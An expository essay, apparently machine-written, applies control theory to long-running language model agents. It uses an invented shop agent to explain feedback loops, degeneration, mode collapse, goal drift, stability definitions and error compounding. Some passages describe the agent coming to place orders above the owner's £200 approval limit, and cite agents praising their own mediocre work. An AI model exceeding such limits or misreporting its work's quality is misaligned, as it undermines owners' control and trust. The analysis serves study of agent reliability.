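# Closed-loop stability of long-running language model agents

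## The agent loop and three ways it goes wrong

A language model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model writes, and adds the results to the model's next input. Developers use such agents to write software, research questions and keep records, and one run can go on for hours. Every step starts from text that earlier steps produced, so a long run is a feedback system. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, has well-developed ideas about when such systems settle, oscillate, stay on target or drift from it. It is much less clear whether those ideas apply to a system made mostly of text, partly because it isn't obvious which part of an agent is the controller.

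### From tokens to a loop

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (chunks of text, each about three-quarters of an English word on average) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, attaches it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The temperature setting governs the draw. The program divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before converting scores to probabilities, so a low temperature widens the favourite's lead and a high one narrows it. At temperature zero the program always takes the favourite and the process becomes deterministic, as Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) noted in *What's the Magic Word?*

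At sampling temperatures above zero, chance matters a good deal. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps. Without any intervention, pairs of runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters of text about 35% of the time. So two agents can diverge even if they were treated identically.

A model's context is all the text available to it at one step. The context window is the limit on that text, including both the input and the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A million tokens is the length of several long novels, but a busy agent can still fill the window.

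To change anything outside its context, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that the surrounding software, the harness, recognises and executes. A tool call might run a command, search the web or write to a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the prompt, and the model answers with either a tool call or a final message. After a tool call, the harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model keeps nothing between queries, so whatever it needs at the next step must be in the next context or in a file or database that the agent can look up. These files and databases are the agent's stored memory, and they outlast the context.

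Write c for the context, y for the model's output, r for the result that comes back, and e for the environment, stored notes and files included. One trip round the agent loop is then:

```
yₜ ~ P( · | cₜ)              the model produces an output
(eₜ₊₁, rₜ) = E(eₜ, yₜ)       the environment changes and returns a result
cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, yₜ, rₜ)         the update rule builds the next context
```

P is the model with its weights fixed, E is the outside world's response, which is partly random because customers and other programs also act, and U is the update rule. The state is the pair (cₜ, eₜ), which contains everything the loop's future depends on. Kaplanski uses a text-only version that omits e, and argues for keeping P and U separate because the same model behaves differently when a different update rule builds its context.

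The simplest rule is to form the next context by appending the output and result to the old one. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. Codex appends even when facts change. If the working directory changes in the middle of a run, it adds a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place. A statement that was true at step 3 and false at step 40 can therefore still be in the context at step 400, along with its correction.

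A replacing rule discards the old context and keeps only the latest output. Such loops appear very sensitive to injected text, and Kaplanski shows that much of this sensitivity comes from the rule. When the experimenter's text replaced the model's output, it became the next context, and nearly every run ended somewhere new. When the model read the same text for one step but its own output still became the next context, only 12 to 32% of runs did.

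Summarising sits between the two. The harness appends until the context gets long, then replaces the older part with a shorter account, a step called compaction. Codex does this automatically past a set number of tokens. In an early version the model wrote an ordinary summary, but by January 2026 OpenAI's service returned an encrypted item instead, so users couldn't read what had been kept. OpenAI has since given Codex another way to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills, introduced with GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, all such schemes are risky because they discard text irreversibly and it is hard to know in advance which tokens a later step will need. Anthropic's solution is to keep a complete log outside the window, from which the harness can fetch slices.

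### A stock list over three steps

In an invented example, an agent keeps the stock list of a small shop, which starts with 10 candles on the shelf and 10 on the list. At step 1, a delivery note arrives for two cases of 24. The model misses the word "two" and writes 34 to the list, while the shelf now holds 58. At step 2, a customer asks for 40 candles. The harness fetches the list, and the model tells the customer that the shop can't fill the order, then buys another case. At step 3, the owner asks which products need watching. The context now holds the figure 34, a refusal based on it and a purchase order based on the refusal. The model writes "candles run short, order early" in its notes file.

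The agent made one mistake, the misreading, and its reasoning in steps 2 and 3 was sound given what was in the context. But the wrong entry came back as input, first through the file and then through the transcript as well. By step 3 there seemed to be several pieces of evidence for a shortage, though all of them came from the same misreading. The misreading is a disturbance, an error that pushes the loop's state away from where it would otherwise go. Under an appending rule, the delivery note is still in the context at step 3, so the model could in principle catch the error. A summary might well keep "candles: 34, running short" and drop the note, and the agent would then need a new outside check, such as a count of the shelf.

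The shop's agent runs three loops at different speeds. The fastest goes from token to token inside a single reply. In Bhargava and colleagues' formal description, each step adds one token to the sequence, either from outside or sampled from the model, and no token is ever removed. The middle loop goes from turn to turn, as outputs and tool results enter the next context. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls.) The slowest loop goes from session to session. A new session starts with an empty context, and only what was saved in notes and files carries over. In a post on harness design for long-running applications, engineers at Anthropic describe doing this deliberately. They clear the context window and start a new agent with a structured file that records the state of the work and the next steps.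 This works only if the file contains enough information for the new agent to continue.

Control engineers know nested loops well. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in physical control systems, describes a fast controller that acts within milliseconds while a language model resets its parameters every few seconds or minutes. The parameters stay fixed between resets. The note about candles works in roughly the same way. It stays constant throughout the next session while the faster loops run, until some step rewrites the file. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies a different loop, in which text written by models becomes training data for later models. That loop is outside the scope here because an agent's weights don't change as it runs.

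### Degeneration, mode collapse and goal drift

Degeneration, the collapse of generated text into repetition or emptiness, is the easiest failure to spot in a transcript. The shop agent sends the same stock query forty times, or ends turn after turn with a blank message, regardless of the results it gets back. A rough test is whether a program that copies the last few lines would correctly predict the next one. Researchers first studied degeneration within single replies and, as Kaplanski recounts, treated it as a fault in how programs sample tokens. One remedy was nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

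Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few of the many it could give, and it may not be visible in any single output. An agent asked to describe fifty products might write fifty serviceable paragraphs, forty-five of which open by mentioning warmth and craftsmanship. A reader would have to compare many of them to notice. Anthropic's post on harness design reports that Claude tended to produce safe, predictable web pages without intervention, and that putting the phrase "museum quality" into the grading criteria pulled the designs towards one look. Some of that narrowing was there before any feedback, so the loop did not cause all of it, and rounds of criticism from a second agent usually made the designs more distinctive. Attributing mode collapse to the loop therefore requires evidence that variety falls as the steps go by.

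Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective or constraints it was given. The agent's text can remain varied and sensible throughout. Suppose the owner wanted an accurate list and told the agent to ask before spending more than £200. Three weeks later, the agent is placing £300 candle orders without asking, because it read in its notes that candles run short, and it hasn't checked a delivery for days. Each step follows from the one before. A reader can detect the drift only by comparing the agent's actions with the original instruction, and must also check that the owner didn't raise the limit in the meantime.

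The failures above are patterns over many steps, unlike a single mistake, and fixing one line doesn't remove them. Misreading the delivery note was a single mistake, and it would probably have stayed one if the owner had corrected the list that evening. But a mistake can start such a pattern, and a model's error rate can rise simply because its context contains its own earlier errors (self-conditioning).

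Accuracy loss from long input alone is harder to isolate. A model may do worse with a very full context window no matter who wrote the text in it. Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens* reports 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on MRCR v2, a test of finding the right passage in a very long conversation. No agent runs in that test and no output returns as input, yet the model still makes errors. The score doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to length, which would take a comparison with short inputs. The clean way to separate the effect of length from the effect of the model's own earlier errors is to replace its history with an equally long context that contains none of those errors and see whether the trouble persists.

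These three failures are easy to confuse. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit, a habit that Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". In a transcript this could look like goal drift, since the agent drops an unfinished objective. But the approaching limit triggered it, and clearing the context window resolved it after compaction alone had not been enough.

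### Plant, controller, sensor, target

Control engineers call the thing they want to influence the plant. In the example from *Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook on feedback control, the plant is a car and the controller is its driver. The driver's eyes are the sensor, which measures what the car is doing, and an actuator turns the driver's decisions into movement. Wind and slopes are disturbances. The reference signal is the target the car should follow, such as a speed limit that changes along the road. Feedback means that the controller acts on the measurement. Driving with closed eyes is open-loop control, which *Overview* notes cannot stabilise a plant that is unstable by itself. But feedback can also cause instability and carry sensor noise into the rest of the system, according to *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to another control textbook.

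The model is naturally the controller and the shop is the plant. The owner's instruction is the target. Tools that read files are sensors, tools that write files or place orders are actuators, and the tool results in the context are the feedback. This explains the candle discrepancy fairly well. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) formally describes an agent as a control loop with only a partial observation of its environment. The shop agent's observation left out what mattered most, the stock on the shelf. It read the list instead, which was its own earlier output. The loop was closed around the list rather than the shelf, so the gap between 34 and 58 never appeared in any measurement.

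Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, use this assignment for agents that run physical equipment. They count the agent's memory, tool outputs and goal among the quantities that change during a run. At the highest of their five levels of agency, the agent revises its own objective, so the target is no longer outside the loop. This makes drift harder to measure, because the target it is measured against can change along with the agent.

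Bhargava and colleagues instead treat the model as the plant and the prompt as the control input. They tested three older models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, by searching for short prompts that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer did this for the true next word of a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time, and four-token prompts were enough for some of the least likely choices. These results make it reasonable to treat the model as a system that inputs can steer, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary inputs divert an agent from its task, because tool results are not usually optimised prompts and one token is not a plan of action.

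*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a third assignment. It treats the harness as the controller because the harness builds the model's context and determines what earlier information is put back into it. As evidence, the paper reports that changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, from 45.9% to 55.4%, while the scores of six leading models under one harness spanned only 4.9 points. This doesn't establish that the harness is the controller, since a controller also performs better when it gets better information. The paper's further claim, that error recovery and coherence over long runs belong to the harness and not the model, seems too strong. When Anthropic moved the harness it had built for Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the new model did not wrap up early as Sonnet 4.5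 had, and the resets that had fixed this problem became unnecessary.

Each assignment describes a real role, because the same model does several of these jobs in one run. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) covers part of this overlap, describing language models both as tools that help people control other systems and as dynamical systems that need regulating themselves. In the shop, the model takes on both roles within a few steps. It is the controller when it orders candles, and the plant when its own earlier refusal, now in the context, shifts what it writes next. If the harness has it write a summary, it also supplies part of the update rule. If it checks its own work, it is also a sensor, and not a very good one, because Anthropic's engineers found that agents tend to praise their own output even when the quality is plainly mediocre. An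 engineer can usually change a car's steering controller without changing the car, but changing the model alters the controller, the plant and sometimes the sensor together, so a result about one of them doesn't automatically hold for the whole loop.

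## What stability means for a process that writes text

Control theory has several exact definitions of stability, and a system can meet one of them and fail another. A loop with a single number in it is enough to tell them apart:

```
x(t+1) = a · x(t) + w(t)
```

Here x is the distance of some quantity from its resting value, a is the loop gain, and w is fresh noise at each step, with mean zero and variance s². In the shop, x could be the gap between the stock list and what is on the shelf. If the agent recounts part of the shelf at every step, and so removes a tenth of the gap, the gain is 0.9. If it never recounts, the whole gap remains and the gain is 1. If it acts on the wrong figure in ways that widen the gap, the gain exceeds 1.

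### The scalar loop

Lyapunov stability concerns the loop without noise. A resting point is Lyapunov stable if runs that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes both as bounds on the distance after k steps. For Lyapunov stability, that distance never exceeds some increasing function of the starting distance that is zero at zero. For asymptotic stability, the bound also shrinks to zero as k grows. At a = 0.9 the scalar loop meets both conditions, since the distance after k steps is 0.9ᵏ times the starting distance. At a = 1 it is only Lyapunov stable, because x stays wherever it starts. Proofs usually rely on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step. For the scalar loop at a = 0.9, x² is a Lyapunov function because each step reduces it by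 19%.

Contraction is defined by comparing two runs with each other, so neither has to settle at a resting point. If both runs receive the same noise, it cancels out of the difference between them, and the gap shrinks by the factor a at each step. If the shop agent is contracting, two copies with different notes but identical deliveries, customers and random draws would behave more and more alike as the effect of the notes faded. Schoellig and colleagues describe a closely related property, incremental stability, which also concerns pairs of trajectories.

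Input-to-state stability brings the disturbances back in. The distance at step k must stay below the sum of a term that depends on the start and dies away, and a term that depends only on the largest disturbance so far. If no disturbance exceeds W, the scalar loop with a between 0 and 1 satisfies

```
|x(t)| ≤ aᵗ · |x(0)| + W / (1 − a)
```

The second term is 10W at a = 0.9, but there is no such bound at a = 1, because a steady push of W moves x by W at every step. So the agent that never looks at the shelf is Lyapunov stable, but small errors in the same direction can still add up without limit.

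Stability in distribution suits loops with random noise, where no single run ever comes to rest. It requires that the probability distribution of x settle to the same limit from every start. The variance v follows v(t+1) = a²·v(t) + s², so for a below 1 it settles at s²/(1 − a²), which at a = 0.9 is about 5.3 times the noise variance. Here are three gains after 50 steps:

| Gain a | Remaining distance, from a start of 1, no noise | Distance under a steady push of 1 per step | Variance, in multiples of s² |
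|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 1,164 | about 65,600 |

At a = 1 the variance grows in proportion to time, and at 1.1 it grows exponentially. In the row for 0.9, random errors of typical size 1 leave x scattered with a standard deviation of only 2.3, but a steady error of the same size pushes it out to 10. So a model that sometimes miscounts in either direction does much less harm than one that always rounds down. Negative gains make x change sign at every step, as when an agent overcorrects. At exactly −1, the noiseless loop alternates between two values forever, which is the simplest limit cycle.

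*Drift No More?* (2025) models conversations with a closely related loop that tracks the divergence between a model and a reference policy. Each turn adds a bias that depends on the current divergence, adds bounded noise, and subtracts the effect of any reminders. Without reminders, a bias of −0.1 times the divergence gives the scalar loop with a gain of 0.9, and a bias of +0.1 times the divergence gives a gain of 1.1. The equation allows a bounded equilibrium but doesn't guarantee one, so the sign of the bias has to be measured.

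People who build agents often use "stability" more loosely. Zhang and colleagues call an agent stable if its expected progress towards the goal does not decrease. By this definition, an agent that sends the same useless query forever is stable, because its progress stays level. So is a fleet of agents that improves slowly on average while the spread between runs grows without limit. This property is reasonable to want, but it differs from the four above.

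### A language model as a Markov chain

There is one stability result that applies to language models exactly. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that a model left to write on its own is stable in distribution. Their premises are these:

1. The vocabulary has a finite number of tokens, T, and the context holds at most K of them. The number of possible contexts is therefore finite, roughly T to the power K.
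2. The weights are fixed, and the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current context. The sequence of contexts is then a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends on the present state and on nothing earlier.
3. Once the context is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one.
4. The temperature is above zero, so every token has some chance of coming next, however small.

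The model can get from any full context to any other in exactly K steps by drawing the target's tokens in order, since each draw has a positive probability by premise 4. The chain is also aperiodic, meaning it isn't locked into a cycle of fixed length, because a context that consists of one token repeated K times can be followed by itself. A finite chain with these two properties has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over contexts that a further step leaves unchanged, and it approaches that distribution from every prompt. Riis gives the corresponding result for n-gram models, which look only at the last few tokens, and adds that the share of time a single run spends in each context also converges. Riis assumes the two properties hold for the fitted model, whereas for a sampled neural network they follow from the positive temperature.

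Zekri and colleagues also bound the speed. After n steps, the probability of being in any given context differs from its long-run value by at most

```
(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)
```

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. Unfortunately ε is absurdly small. GPT-3, from 2020, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048, which makes some 10⁹⁶²⁸ full contexts. The probabilities of reaching them from any one starting point add up to 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, and the bound stays close to 1 for about 10⁹⁶³¹ tokens. Actual convergence may be much faster, since this is only an upper limit. But the theorem offers no useful estimate of how much faster. (The paper illustrates its bound with ε set to one in a million, a value that a chain of this size can't have.)

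The same paper includes an experiment with a tiny GPT-like model trained on 40 binary digits, in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even. With contexts of up to three digits, there are only 14 states, so the chain can be computed in full. The proof covers all three temperatures tested, but the chain reached its stationary distribution in 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, and had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

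### Slow escape

Suppose an agent has two regimes, ordinary work and repetition. At each step, it moves from work to repetition with probability 0.0001, and from repetition back to work with probability 0.00001. These invented figures define a Markov chain with a unique stationary distribution. In the long run, the agent spends 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.00001), or about 91%, of its steps in repetition.

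Yet a run of 1,000 steps that starts in ordinary work enters repetition with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Averaged over such runs, repetition takes up a little under 5% of the steps. The chain takes around 9,000 steps to move 63% of the way to its long-run shares. So the stationary distribution is a very poor description of what the developer will see in runs of this length, even though every premise of the theorem holds.

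A 1,000-step run that starts repeating itself halfway through has only about a 0.5% chance of escaping in the remaining 500 steps. Tests can also miss the problem. Thirty runs of 1,000 steps would all avoid repetition about 5% of the time by chance, so a developer could release an agent that spends most of a very long deployment repeating itself.

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) reports a practical case of slow escape in BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. BERT generated a chain of sentences by repeatedly resampling individual words. Once the chain had produced "Papua New Guinea", it was unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two stayed the same. To fix this, the researchers gave the chain a 0.001 chance on each pass of restarting from a fully masked sentence. In the two-regime example, restarting into ordinary work with that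 probability at every step would cut the long-run share of repetition from 91% to about 9%. It would also interrupt healthy work about once every thousand steps, which may or may not be a good trade.

### Tools, users and excluded tokens

A working agent violates several of the premises. Its context contains text that the model did not write, and its state includes the environment. That state can still follow a Markov chain, but the argument that every state can reach every other state fails. No sequence of model outputs will make an accurate shelf count return 10 when 58 candles are there. If the harness puts the date in each context, no state ever recurs, and the chain has no stationary distribution. When the owner raises the spending limit at step 500, the transition probabilities change, so the run has no fixed distribution to converge to.

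Premise 3 assumes a sliding context, so the owner's instruction drops out after K tokens, and in the long run the agent's behaviour does not depend on it. For an agent with a job to do, this kind of convergence would be total goal drift. A harness that keeps the instruction in every context prevents this, because the long-run behaviour then depends on the instruction.

Models also write a special token to end a reply. If the program halts there, the end is an absorbing state, one that the chain never leaves. The proof in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) uses the standard fact that a finite chain in which every state can reach an absorbing state will get to one with probability 1. The stationary distribution of such a model therefore puts all its probability on the end state. In the terms of *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), the process is not ergodic,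 because no other state can be reached from the end. An agent keeps running only because the harness or a user starts the next turn with text from outside.

Decoding can remove the fourth premise without anyone noticing. Nucleus sampling gives every token outside its chosen set a probability of exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example from GPT-2, an older model, which assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". With a threshold of 0.95, the sampler keeps only "is" and discards reasonable continuations such as "was". If every token in a repeating passage has a probability above 0.95 given the text before it, the sampler can never leave the loop, and a chain can contain several such loops. Like any finite chain, it still has at least one stationary distribution, but there may be many, and which one a run ends up in can depend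 on the prompt.

At temperature zero the process is deterministic. If it has finitely many possible contexts and receives no outside input, it must eventually revisit a context, and from then on it repeats the same sequence. Every such process therefore ends in a fixed point or a limit cycle. But the cycle could be far longer than any run, so this proof doesn't explain why models fall into short loops as often as they do.

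### Eslami and Yu's stability budget

The Markov result treats the agent as a black box that emits tokens. Eslami and Yu start from the other end, with a physical plant and a controller whose parts an AI agent can change while it runs. Their augmented state contains the state of the plant, the agent's memory, the adjustable parameters of the controller, the choice of controller, the layout of the workflow and a description of the goal. They define agency as the authority to change the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the workflow or the goal during operation, and they grade it in five levels. The shop examples are invented:

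| Level | What the agent can change while running | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows a fixed policy | Reorder whenever the list falls below 20 |
| 2 | Its memory and its parameters | Adjust the threshold of 20 after each week's sales |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses | Switch between reordering by threshold and by forecast |
| 4 | How the parts fit together | Insert a shelf count before every order |
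| 5 | The goal and the design | Decide to minimise spending instead of shortages |

Their first theorem covers levels 2 and 3 together. Assume that each strategy, used alone with its parameters frozen, makes an energy function of the plant's state decay at a rate of at least γ. Changing the parameters while the plant runs slows the decay by at most Lρ, where ρ limits the speed of adaptation and L measures how sensitive the energy is to it. Each switch of strategy can multiply the energy by a factor of up to ν, because a state that is nearly at rest for one strategy may be far from rest for another. The energy falls overall if the decay between switches outweighs the jumps, and that happens when the average time between switches exceeds

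```
ln ν / (γ − Lρ)
```

Faster adaptation shrinks the denominator, so the agent has to wait longer between switches. Delay has a similar effect because it reduces the decay rate. Eslami and Yu add up the time spent sensing, reasoning, calling tools and replanning, and reduce the rate in proportion to the total. With the values from their simulations (γ = 0.609 per second and ν = 2.2), the minimum time between switches is 1.30 seconds. Mild adaptation (ρ = 0.15) raises it to 1.61 seconds, and a delay of 0.03 seconds without adaptation raises it to 1.48 seconds.

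An agent that always picks the strategy that currently looks best can still destabilise the system it controls by switching too often. One of the paper's remedies is hysteresis, in which the agent changes strategy only when its score for the alternatives crosses one threshold, and changes back only when the score crosses a second threshold in the opposite direction. If the score can change only at a limited rate, the gap between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches.

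A second theorem is meant to cover adaptation, goal revision, delay, switching and reconfiguration together. It subtracts a penalty for each from γ and concludes that the system is stable if the result is positive. This shared budget is a plausible rule, but it has no valid proof because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. They require the energy to be at least proportional to the squared size of the whole reduced state, including the controller's parameters and goals, and also to decay exponentially when those parameters and goals are held still. If the parameters are held at anything other than zero, the energy can't fall below the amount they contribute, so it can't decay to zero. The assumptions are consistent only when the parameters and goals are all zero, which leaves nothing to adapt. The first theorem avoids this contradiction because its energy function measures only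 the plant's distance from rest, and the same change would probably repair the second.

The simulations use no language model, only a two-variable linear system that switches between two modes, each stable on its own. For the system without adaptation or delay, the paper reports an observed edge of stability at about 1.2 seconds between switches in one place and about 1.35 in another. The lower figure is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees stability everywhere above 1.30 seconds, but the higher one would mean that the estimated constants are slightly off. Eslami and Yu test the full budget in two cases. The case with slow adaptation, four seconds between switches and little delay has a margin of +0.217 and converges. The case with fast adaptation, 0.4 seconds between switches and more delay has a margin of −4.662 and diverges. They conclude that the sign of the margin is a reliable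 early warning, but two cases so far apart, with all three quantities changed together, are weak evidence for that. A negative margin also doesn't prove instability, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Applying this analysis to the shop agent would require values for γ, L and ν. Eslami and Yu admit that verifying such bounds "may be nontrivial" for decision processes that involve large language models. Their equations include a term for ambiguity in language, which they set to zero. For now, only the qualitative advice applies, which is to let the loop settle before changing its rules again and to count thinking time as delay.

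### Model error as an outside disturbance

*Large Language Models in the Loop* assumes that the fast controller under the language model is a conventional one that engineers have already shown to be stable. It treats each parameter the model sets, such as a target or a limit, as the ideal value plus an error, which enters the loop as an outside disturbance. Slow replies count as delay. A failed call counts as a lost message, so the controller keeps the previous value. If the loop is stable, the plant stays within a band whose width depends on the size of the model's errors and the time between calls.

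This argument assumes that the conventional loop is input-to-state stable, that the controller's response to a wrong parameter is at most proportional to the error, and that large model errors are rare, with a known limit on their frequency. The second condition prevents a small error in the parameter from causing a large error in the action. The survey calls the result "a design template, not a theorem", and later concedes that nobody can yet supply the limit on model error, because models remain confident when they are wrong. Even a known limit on frequency would be weaker than a limit on size. If 1% of calls produce an error above some threshold, independently of each other, a run of 300 calls has a 95% chance of at least one such error.

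For agents that read their own output, the word "outside" is the bigger problem. Take the scalar loop at a = 0.9 and suppose the model's error has a part that grows with the existing deviation, say 0.15x plus fresh noise. Then

```
x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 0.15·x(t) + noise = 1.05·x(t) + noise
```

and the loop is unstable, although the conventional part was stable and the error was small whenever x was small. An engineer who measured the model's error near the resting point would have found nothing wrong. Self-conditioning is a dependence of this kind. The survey's template is therefore safest where the model sees fresh measurements and little of its own past, which is close to the supervisory role that it recommends and quite far from a coding agent on its four-hundredth step.

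### Distances, bounds and stable errors

Lyapunov stability, contraction and input-to-state stability all depend on a distance between states, and text has no built-in distance. The number of edits between two texts is a poor substitute because it doesn't track behaviour. Changing "£200" to "£2000" in the owner's instruction adds one character and removes most of the protection, while a paraphrase can change every word without affecting what the agent does. Edit distance also makes the formal definition of asymptotic stability too easy to satisfy. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so a run that starts less than one edit from a fixed point starts exactly on it and, in a deterministic loop, stays there. Every text that reproduces itself is therefore asymptotically stable by the formal definition, however fragile it is. A more useful measure for text is the size of the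 basin of attraction, meaning how large a disturbance the loop recovers from.

Stability in distribution avoids this problem because it compares probabilities rather than texts. The usual measure, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It doesn't consider how similar the wording of two texts is, and it treats a harmless change of phrasing the same as a deleted spending limit. Convergence can also take as long as it did in the examples above.

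Even if someone settles on a distance, contraction still requires a Lipschitz constant below 1. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, effectively a worst-case loop gain. Computing it exactly for a neural network is hard, and standard self-attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, has no finite constant over all inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) instead enforces a limit during training. Its 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

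The model with the very large bound operated far from its worst case. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the bound is not evidence of erratic behaviour. A bound above 1 means only that stability cannot be proved this way. The bound also applies to the network's numerical output, but the program then has to draw a token, and an arbitrarily small shift in two nearly equal probabilities can change which token it draws.

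Most experiments replace text with embeddings, lists of numbers that a second model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings can be measured, but *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) treats embeddings as a projection of the real state, which is text. This projection discards information that can affect what an agent does next. For example, two agents can produce the same sentence, and so the same embedding, while their notes files differ and their next actions diverge.

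Tacheny also redefines terms to fit what an experimenter can observe. In Tacheny's usage, a loop is "contractive" if, from some step onwards, its outputs stay in one cluster of similar embeddings, with a few outliers allowed. This is a property of a single run, whereas contraction in control theory means that two runs get closer together. A loop that stays on whatever topic it started with would pass Tacheny's test from every start, even if runs from different starts never got any closer. Convergence measured in embeddings is evidence about where a loop goes, but, as Tacheny acknowledges, a finite number of steps can't establish what happens in the limit.

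Even with a perfect distance measure, a loop can be stable around a wrong value. The x in the scalar loop measures distance from the resting value, which need not be correct. The shop agent that reads 34 from its list, reasons from 34 and writes 34 back is at a fixed point, even if 34 is wrong. That fixed point may be very stable if the agent's summaries and notes all repeat the figure. If the owner then mentions in passing that the shelf looks full, the remark acts as a disturbance, and a strongly damped loop will suppress it. Low gain is desirable only if the resting value is correct or the loop includes the true measurement.

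Some of what an owner wants is safety, which Schoellig and colleagues distinguish from stability and define through forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a run that starts inside it never leaves. "Never spend more than £200 without asking" is a safety requirement. Such requirements are often easier to enforce than stability because they don't require a measure of distance between texts. A harness that blocks every order above £200 until the owner approves it only has to check one number, and it works just as well when the agent's reasoning has drifted. But it wouldn't stop a long series of £190 orders for candles that the shop already has.

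## How errors accumulate, feed on themselves and are recovered from

Suppose the shop agent misreads one delivery note in fifty, an error rate of 2% per step. Over a run of several hundred steps, the outcome also depends on what happens after each error. If errors are permanent, at least one will almost certainly spoil the run. If the agent usually notices and repairs them, the list will be right most of the time. If errors in the context make further errors more likely, the rate will rise above 2%.

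### Permanent errors and the horizon formula

The simplest model gives every step the same probability p of success, treats the steps as independent and counts the run as failed after one error. The chance of getting through t steps is then pᵗ. The horizon is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

With a required success rate s of 50%, the horizon is 34 steps when the per-step success rate p is 0.98, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. Raising s to 90% shortens the horizon at p = 0.99 to about 10 steps.

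In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this model to argue that autoregressive language models, which write each token from the tokens before it, are doomed. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page of notes, reproduces the argument. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. At e = 1%, half of all answers would go wrong within about 70 tokens, or some 50 words. Training can reduce e but never to zero, so LeCun concluded that the models had to stop being autoregressive.

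*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. For a fixed success rate, halving a small error rate e roughly doubles the horizon, so an improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step looks trivial on a single-step test but takes the agent twice as far. LeCun instead holds e fixed and lets the answer grow. Both inferences are valid if the model of errors is right.

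Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. But he repeated in September 2025 that autoregressive LLMs are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

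The assumption that errors are permanent is the easiest to refute. A reply in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, which couldn't happen if every error were permanent.

Another participant in that discussion thought a deeper problem remained, because a model's text differs slightly from human text at each token and the differences multiply. After n tokens, the model's text is less probable as human writing than typical human text of the same length, by a factor of about e^(−nτ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and τ is the mismatch per token. A long run would therefore take the model ever further from its training data. The post's author replied that an exact sequence can be very improbable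 and still make sense. The derivation also assumes that τ is positive, which isn't guaranteed. For example, a model with perfectly human probabilities that always picked the most likely token would usually write text that is more probable than typical human text.

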